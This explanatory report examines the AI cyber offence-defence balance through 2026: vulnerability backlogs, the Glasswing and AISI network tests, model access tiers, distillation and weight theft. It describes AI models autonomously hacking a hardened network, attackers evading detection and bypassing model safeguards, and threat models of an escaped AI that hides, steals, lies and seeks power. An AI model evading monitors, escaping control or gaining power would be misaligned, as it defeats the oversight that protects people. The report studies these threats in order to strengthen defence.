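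Anthropic gave some reasons to treat the figure of 75 with caution. By convention, maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and the project was only about six weeks old. Anthropic had probably also missed some fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But it acknowledged a shortage of people. Several maintainers said they were severely overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, presumably not counting those still unpatched.

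Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Security, a tool that helps business customers scan and repair their own code. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That total isn't directly comparable with the 75 because it includes flaws of any severity. But Anthropic attributed much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while most open-source projects rely on volunteers who first have to receive and assess a confidential report.

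Mozilla's experience supports this explanation. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla has its own developers, so it could fix the flaws the stronger model found.

### Later figures

By October the number of discoveries was far higher. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and scans of open-source software found another 5,500 up to October. More than 33,000 were serious. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey.

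Those are counts of flaws found, and checking had fallen behind even before repairs began. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 suspected open-source flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

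The harshest assessment comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. In September its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 202 fixes among the 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public records (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) updates the count to 2 November, when there were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. In the eight weeks between the two counts, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

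This makes the project look worse than it was. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total includes every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked it. Many will turn out to be harmless or repeated. Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it matches another of its own, but VulnCheck took the roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. The records probably miss many fixes too, since VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of recorded fixes.

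These corrections are too small to close the gap. Even if only a tenth of the new findings were real and the records missed nine out of ten fixes, there would have been nearly 1,200 new flaws and only 150 repairs.

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. Many of the flaws may be of little use to criminals. But someone has already dealt with most of them, so the low number is weak evidence of what would happen if attackers got a comparable model and searched unpatched software themselves.

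### The treadmill

A better model finds flaws that earlier models missed, so defenders have more to repair. If they discover *D* flaws a month and repair *R*, the backlog grows by *D* − *R* a month. Whether another frontier model helps depends largely on whether defenders were already keeping up with repairs.

A team that can repair 20 flaws a month and has six months before attackers catch up can make 120 repairs. This example assumes that attackers will then have the stronger model and find every flaw it can find. All the numbers in the example are illustrative.

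| The team's situation | Open after six months without the stronger model | Open after six months with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 flaws already known, 50 more for the stronger model to find | 50 | 0 |
| 300 flaws already known, 200 more for the stronger model to find | 380 | 380 |
| The same 500 flaws, but the stronger model doubles the speed of repair | 380 | 260 |

The team with the short list has time to spare, and the stronger model finds more flaws for it to repair. The team with the long list makes 120 repairs with either model, so finding 200 more flaws doesn't help it unless the stronger model also speeds up repairs. A cheaper model that doubled the speed of repair would help that team just as much.

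The long list might still be worth having if the stronger model can identify which flaws are most dangerous. Suppose attackers could make serious use of only 50 of the 500. A team that knew which 50 could fix them all in the available time. This is the strongest argument for giving a powerful model to defenders who are already overwhelmed, and it depends on the model identifying those flaws reliably.

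Finding a flaw does not create it, but a longer backlog still does harm. Somebody has to read each report, which takes time away from repairs, and every unpatched flaw on a list is a secret that may leak. The backlog cannot shrink when developers release new models faster than maintainers can work through the old findings. If a new model arrived every six months and revealed 200 more flaws, the team above would fall another 80 behind each time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, released Mythos 5 in June and had moved on to Mythos 5.1 by October.

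The race to find flaws before attackers do need not go on forever. Software that nobody changes has a limited number of flaws, and developers can use strong models to catch flaws in new code before release. Many Glasswing partners already do this, and many also use Mythos Preview to write patches, which raises *R* directly. The patches need checking, though. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written fixes can introduce new security problems.

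### When word gets out before the fix

Attackers can sometimes end a head start without an equal model, just by learning that a particular flaw exists. An emergency involving PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, showed this in October 2026. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reported that researchers had used AI to find two flaws in PHP that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Both had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

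The PHP project planned to announce the flaws and release the patches together, so that attackers would get no warning. But news of the flaws leaked a day early, and their catalogue numbers circulated online, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). The project brought the release forward to 21 October.

Website operators then had to install the patches in a hurry. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared packages for them, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) recounts that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had worked. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took some supporting services offline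 until it could patch them safely.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws before the public leak and four days before the patches came out, so at least one attacker may not have needed the leak. That attacker had either found a flaw independently or heard about it privately.

The head start had been long enough to avoid all this. In EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), the PHP Foundation says a shortage of specialists and the need for consensus slowed work on one of the flaws for months. It plans to change how it makes security decisions and is looking for steady funding. A stronger model might have found the flaw sooner or suggested a patch, but the maintainers would still have had to agree on a fix.

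A longer backlog makes this kind of failure more likely. The longer a flaw goes unpatched, the more time attackers have to rediscover it, and the more likely it is that someone who knows about it will accidentally reveal details.

### Who gets early access

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners mainly for how many people depend on their software. This is a sensible use of a scarce resource, since one repair by Apple or Microsoft can protect a vast number of users, but it left most defenders waiting. In June, the project had about 200 participants, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. OpenAI was also restricting its strongest cyber capabilities to defenders it trusted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that such programmes give AI companies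 a say in which security firms and teams can use the best tools.

Anthropic widened access in stages. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, partly by patching known flaws. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals whom the company has vetted:

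- *Defense Access* covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities.
- *Red Team Access* adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems to test their security.
- *Specialized Access* has the fewest safeguards. It is for a small number of organisations, including the existing Glasswing partners.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access. According to Anthropic's support pages, independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply as individuals for Defense Access, while organisations with business accounts can apply for any level of access.

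Access to a strong model does not give maintainers more time. In October, Anthropic also began offering open-source projects free scans whose results go straight to maintainers without prior human review. This removes Anthropic's review bottleneck by leaving the projects to check the results. By the time of VulnCheck's November article, curl had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

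Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the guide to the service, says the service is for established, critical projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Brand-new projects do not usually qualify. This restriction is reasonable because an overwhelmed team would gain little from more reports, but it means the service helps least the projects that are furthest behind.

Most organisations write little of their own software. A hospital can do without early access if its suppliers have it and write patches promptly, and if the hospital has staff to install them. It is much worse off if its equipment depends on a small open-source project whose volunteers are months behind.

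## When a weaker defender is enough

A hospital that can rely on its suppliers' patches to keep attackers out may still need much better AI to stop a break-in already under way. Whether a weaker defender is enough depends on the kind of contest and on how much both sides have already invested in it.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Political scientists often express the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that a fixed ratio assumes $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million of defences, which need not be true. They write the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment, *A*, and the defender's, *D*, and ask how the balance changes as *D* grows.

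An army can walk around a wall that covers only half of a country's border, so the first half of the wall achieves little and the second half is worth far more. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have done better.

In their models of both invasions and software attacks, extra investment helps the attacker when both sides have invested little, because the attacker can look for places the defender has not covered, but it helps the defender once both have invested a lot and the defender has few places left to cover. They call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. They doubt that it applies to missile defence, but think it may apply to defence against swarms of drones.

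A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work for software. A program has 100 flaws, and one scan with an AI model has a 20 per cent chance of finding any given flaw. After *n* scans, the chance of having missed it is 0.8ⁿ. The attacker and the defender run the same number of scans independently, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can then use the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which number on average

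100 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.8ⁿ.

| Scans by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, flaws the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 |
| 3 | 49 | 25 |
| 10 | 89 | 10 |
| 20 | 99 | 1 |

The defender is worse off with three scans than with one, even though it has kept pace with the attacker. By 20 scans, hardly anything is left to attack.

A weaker model might have only a 10 per cent chance of finding each flaw per scan. About 42 scans with this model protect the program as well as 20 with the better one, so a defender who can run about twice as many scans doesn't need the better model. But more scans don't help with flaws the weaker model cannot find at all. If five of the 100 flaws are too subtle for it, the attacker will still have about five usable flaws.

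The example also assumes that repair is instant and that nobody adds new flaws. If the defender could repair only 30 of the 100 flaws in time, chosen at random, an attacker with 20 scans would have about 69 left to use. More searching by both sides would then help only the attacker. An open-source project with a long backlog is in roughly this position, whereas curl seems to be much further along in finding and fixing its flaws.

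### Defences built before the attack

Many defences work without anyone outthinking the attacker during the attack. A hardware security key, a small device that proves a user's identity, responds only to the genuine website's address. An AI model might write a convincing email that leads an employee to a fake login page, but the key will not work there. Programming languages that prevent most memory errors remove a whole class of flaws, including ones that nobody has found. Carlini and colleagues expect hard barriers like these to hold up against AI.

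Biological defence has similar examples. An air filter traps virus particles whether the virus evolved naturally or someone designed it with a frontier model. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known pathogen and toxin sequences using a database and fairly simple software. Screening is more vulnerable to better AI than filtration, because a designer might find an unfamiliar sequence that does the same harm. The screening software would then have to predict what a sequence does, but a specialised biology model might manage that without being able to write an exploit or plan an attack.

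Evidence from real attacks in 2026 mostly favours this sort of preparation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed much of the rise to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. But it found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations that had already dealt with the familiar weaknesses would have been much less vulnerable to these attackers.

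It is harder to say how long this will last. Attackers have little reason to look for new weaknesses while old ones still work, so we can infer little from their current methods about what they could do against a well-prepared target.

### A hardened network with nobody defending it

AISI built such a target in 2026. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to an invented company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. In its earlier simulated networks, AISI deliberately left a way in for the AI to find, but not in this one.

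AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
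|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its simulated networks before. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model can earn that rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

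Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had no passwords but started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer possible ways in.

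Sol's failure is the most worrying result for a defender one generation behind. If the invented company had used Sol to test its own security, it might have concluded after a dozen failed attacks that the network was safe, when a slightly newer model could break in every time. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so more runs might have made up for some of its weakness. But the company could not have known how many runs were enough.

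The gap between generations also looks larger on a test like this than on a collection of separate problems. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a big difference, but Sol still solved some. A long attack magnifies differences because every step has to work. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, with no second chances, completes a 20-step attack about 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time.

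### When defenders have to respond in time

Long attacks also give a defender many chances to detect them. If a weak monitoring system had a 10 per cent chance of spotting each of the 20 steps, it would catch the attack 88 per cent of the time. One alarm may be enough, since the defender can disconnect the affected machine. However, a more capable attacker may be stealthier. If stealth cut the chance of detection to 1 per cent per step, the defender would catch only 18 per cent of attacks.

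AISI's test did not measure how well Sol would have done as the defender. In that role, Sol would have had an administrator's powers to read activity logs and cut off suspicious machines, while GPT-6.2 Astra tried to avoid attention. Finding the route into a hardened network may be much harder than noticing that somebody is using it. Astra's median attack lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a human security team time to act if something alerted it. To find out whether a weaker defender is good enough, somebody would have to run the two models against each other.

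A better model may not help much if something else is causing the delay. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI much more freely than defenders can. Attackers get a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm. Defenders often cannot tell whether an action has helped, and because they work on live systems, a hasty patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

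Suppose an AI monitor takes five minutes to recognise an attack and a manager takes an hour to approve a response. A better model that recognised it in one minute would shorten the total from 65 minutes to 61. If the attacker needed half an hour to do serious damage, both responses would come too late. The defender would gain far more by deciding in advance which actions the AI may take without approval, such as disconnecting one laptop for ten minutes. The NCSC suggests judging such actions partly by how much they affect and how easily someone can reverse them.

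Capability matters more once waiting for approval is no longer the main delay. If two AI systems are fighting over a network within seconds, a defender that misunderstands the attack may disconnect the wrong machines, leave the attacker another way back in, or cause the damage the attacker intended by shutting down a critical service. A weaker model is a poor substitute for a stronger one here, though few organisations would yet trust any model to respond without supervision.

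### An attacker with its own aims

An AI system that nobody controls raises a different problem, because it would not need a person to direct it and might pursue influence for years. Some people expect other AI systems to keep it in check. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, parodies their position as "My good AI will take down your rogue AI".

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined the idea more carefully in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a game theory argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt. The second player in such a game cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same plan. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence over the future, a group of people with similar resources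 has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much. They don't need to know yet what they want to do with that influence.

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. We can divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can use its resources as well as the AI can, people should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. This argument, which Christiano took from the researcher Jessica Taylor, implies that a rogue AI is manageable as long as it starts with a small share of resources.

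The argument does not work for a defender whose AI is much weaker, because it requires each group to do as well as the misaligned system. A large advantage in resources only delays the point at which a faster-growing opponent catches up. If the AI started with 1 per cent of resources and doubled them every year while people's resources grew by 50 per cent, it would catch up in about 16 years.

Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail, starting with the possibility that aligned AI is hard to build. Critics have pressed other objections:

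- People cannot copy a surprise attack by an AI that they do not know exists.
- People need food, clean air and a functioning society. An AI that needs none of these can threaten to destroy them, and people gain nothing by making the same threat.
- An AI that does only what people currently approve of may have to reject a good strategy because they don't understand it.

Supporters of the assumption reply that it doesn't require imitation, only some strategy that works as well. Against a surprise attack, that might mean searching for hidden AI systems and protecting the power grid in advance. This answers the first objection reasonably well, but defenders would have to start before they knew who the enemy was. The threat of mutual ruin is harder to answer. The argument about shares of influence depends on there being a fixed amount to divide, and a war that made the world uninhabitable would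 leave people with nothing, whatever their share had been.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, was more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work. Byrnes imagines careful developers building AGI they can control, and less careful people later releasing AGI that nobody controls. He doubts that the controlled systems could protect everyone else, even if they came first and had more resources.

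Destruction is often easier than protection. Releasing a pathogen, for example, could take much less work than protecting billions of people from it. An out-of-control AGI can also steal, lie and break laws whenever that helps, while a controlled one needs permission from its owners, who may not trust it with much power, and from governments that may not want it changing their infrastructure. Byrnes thinks a reliable defence would require either preparing the world far more thoroughly than people are likely to accept, or preventing anyone from releasing an out-of-control AGI.

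A newly escaped AI would have to obtain computers and money without attracting attention, while its opponents could search for it openly. Governments also tend to allow drastic measures in an emergency, so they might quickly loosen the rules that constrain defenders. Tabarrok argues from history that new technologies have seldom shifted the balance between attack and defence very far, despite frequent predictions that they would.

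The first reply is strong if the escape is early and clumsy, but weaker if the system can hide or find human help. Emergency powers are of little use if the decisive damage takes days and the necessary equipment takes years to install. The historical argument should make us doubt confident predictions of disaster. But past attackers were people who usually wanted some part of the world to survive, so a long record without a catastrophe is weak evidence about an attacker that might not want that.

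If Byrnes is right, making the controlled AI stronger solves only part of the problem, because even a brilliant defensive plan does nothing while its owners refuse permission to carry it out. His argument supports preparation and denial more than outmatching. The first developer might also be tempted by it to use its AI to stop everyone else from building their own, which would require a much larger lead and far more power than defending a network does.

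### What can stand in for capability

Defenders have access to their own systems, an advantage that does not depend on having the best model. An outside attacker has to guess how a network is arranged, while its owner can read the settings and the source code. For two weeks, AISI staff and a range of frontier models searched a test copy of AISI's own cloud platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise shows how much a defender can inspect without breaking in first, but because AISI used strong models, it doesn't show that weak ones would have found the same mistakes.

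The substitutes for a stronger model work under different conditions:

| Substitute | Enough when | Not enough when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers: more scans, computers or staff | The weaker model can find the same problems, only less often | Some problems are beyond it, or repairs cannot keep up |
| Preparation | It blocks a whole class of attacks, and people have installed it | The attacker finds a route that the designers did not foresee |
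| Privileged access | The defender can inspect its systems and shut parts down quickly | The attacker has gained the same access, or approval takes too long |
| Narrow tools | The task is specific, such as recognising a dangerous DNA sequence | The attacker can switch to a method that the tool was not built for |

Numbers can also matter between countries. The United States has more computing power than China, so it could run more defensive AI even if the two had equally good models. But a country cannot use that advantage to protect a water company that has nobody to install patches.

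Defenders have the most reason to match the attacker's model when their system is well prepared and its remaining weaknesses are too subtle for older models to find. Even then, they may not need the strongest model all the time. A company could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack its network before criminals have anything comparable, repair what it finds, and leave everyday monitoring to cheaper software. A typical run in AISI's test cost $168, so the search would cost much less than most security audits. However, OpenAI gives the less restricted version of the model only to approved users. The company would have to repeat the search when attackers were about to get a better model, but it would not need one far beyond anything they could soon obtain.

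## How the defender's model reaches attackers

A company that tests its network with the strongest available model keeps its advantage only until attackers have a comparable one, which they may get from the defenders' side. Attackers can train a model on the defenders' model's answers, steal its weights, misuse an account with access to it, hire someone who worked on it, or learn that such a model is possible and build their own. If they could not have got a comparable model without this help, whoever built the first one also caused the threat to arrive sooner.

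### Copying the answers

Distillation requires only access to the stronger model. A rival sends it many tasks and trains its own model to imitate the best answers. The rival's model gains skill at those tasks, usually without the original's safeguards. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to assemble 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

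Collecting a model's answers can be quick, though training on them takes longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of gathering more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

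Banning accounts does little to slow this. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill, and shares what it finds with other AI companies. Developers can also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is useful training material. DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer and write it out.

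The surest way to slow a model's spread to attackers is to keep it off general sale. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a rival could not query it through an ordinary account.

### Accusations and replies

The White House took up the companies' complaint on 23 April, when its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and help them build defences (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). But he also wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026).

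In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further and named six Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them. The agencies advised AI companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. This could spoil the training data, but customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

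China's commerce ministry had already denied in July that Chinese companies distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was common in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In its reply to the September advisory, it called distillation a "neutral technical method", accused the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

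The charge of double standards has some merit. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models, although the makers of those models chose to publish them. Several American companies also worry about a crackdown. In July Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful data collection (Caixin Global, *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026). That dispute is mainly about law and fairness, but to estimate how long a head start will last, a defender needs to know how much distillation helps.

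### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Nathan Lambert, who has helped train open models, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns Anthropic described. He thought this was enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, while DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. But he did not consider distillation crucial to these companies' success, because the best models now depend heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks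 and learns from its own successes and failures. A stronger model's answers cannot replace those attempts, so the rival still needs a lot of computing power. Beren (2026) makes the same point in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models and uses the copied data mostly to give a model a starting point for reinforcement learning.

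The agencies' claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is doubtful, at least if it means that Fable made much difference. Lambert argued in *How distillation is used today* that the timing made any effect unlikely. Export controls limited Fable 5 to three days on sale in June before it returned at the end of the month. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had less than three weeks in all to collect answers from Fable, and it also had to train on them.

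Kimi K3 was also much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July, partly on the exploit-writing tasks in ExploitBench (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Even if Moonshot copied Fable, it had little chance to copy its hacking ability, because Fable's classifiers block requests for exploits.

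Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. When Moonshot announced it in October, the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training but kept general coding skills (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) nevertheless found it about as capable as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. This fits Carlini and colleagues' view that hacking ability grows out of general skill at programming and reasoning. If they are right, a rival that distils another model's ordinary programming work can also get better at hacking, even if that model's developer blocks every request for an exploit.

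Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most useful attempt to measure the benefit of distillation. Epoch thinks distillation could let a rival get close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The savings from distillation can be much larger for a single narrow skill. Epoch calls the evidence patchy, and some of it comes from American companies distilling their own models.

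So distillation probably saves a rival months of work, but the rival still has to do some of the development itself. Distillation alone cannot turn a poorly equipped criminal group into a frontier developer, but such a group can wait for a company with more computing power to distil a model and publish the weights.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals the model's weights gets its full capability at once. The thief needs enough chips to run the model, but no training data or research staff.

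The size of the file offers some protection. A model with three trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes. If its developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying the model out takes about 35 days, which gives a security team a good chance to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They do not help against a thief who can switch them off or carry the weights out on a disk.

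*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, is the standard assessment of this problem. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security. The first level stops amateurs, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that no developer could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

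Developers have shown little sign of reaching it since. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 covered criminal groups and corporate spies, but excluded state hackers who target the company specifically. When Anthropic revised its scaling policy in February 2026, it still cited RAND's judgement that the top level was out of reach. In a June memorandum, President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft and to adopt them faster (The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*). These aims conflict if faster adoption means running models in more places.

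Better models also make it easier to steal model weights. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, repeats an account that Mythos could break into the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network. Neither shows that a model could steal its successor's weights from a closely monitored data centre, but a developer whose security stays the same becomes easier to steal from with each new generation of models.

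No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known, though a victim might not notice a theft or might not disclose it. The nearest precedent is Meta's first LLaMA model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

### EternalBlue

Intelligence agencies have also lost control of attack tools. The NSA developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Nakashima and Timberg (2017) reported in the *Washington Post* that the agency used it for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

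In May, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked up more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, NotPetya combined EternalBlue with other tools to spread from Ukraine through the networks of several multinational companies. Western governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

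The theft may not have been the first leak. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used variants of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Symantec suspected that the group had observed an NSA attack and reconstructed the tools from it.

Project Glasswing differs from this case because Anthropic reports the flaws it finds so that people can fix them, while the NSA kept its flaw open to spy through it. The two cases become more alike if a government withholds the flaws a model finds. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* relays a report that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, and that the agency could use it to attack networks in countries including China and Iran.

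A stolen model would also be harder to recover from than a stolen exploit. Microsoft's patch protected any machine that had it against EternalBlue, and it came out two months before the WannaCry attack. No patch can disable a copied model, and attackers could keep using it to find new flaws. However, a stolen model would be harder to use, because a frontier model needs expensive hardware, while an exploit is a small file that anyone with an ordinary computer can use.

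### People with permission

An attacker who misuses an account can use a model without having a copy of it. The misuse can start on the day of release, and the developer can end it by closing the account. Attackers may disguise their requests, buy access from a reseller or bypass the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable. In May, Google reported that a criminal had used a frontier model to find a way past two-factor authentication and build a working exploit for it. According to The Next Web, this was the first known case of an attacker exploiting a zero-day flaw that AI had discovered.

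Classifiers and identity checks slow this kind of misuse, and records of customers' requests can help trace it. Restricting access to trusted organisations slows it more, but each extra organisation adds employees who might misuse the model and accounts an intruder might take over. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows why a programme as large as Project Glasswing cannot rely on every participant being trustworthy.

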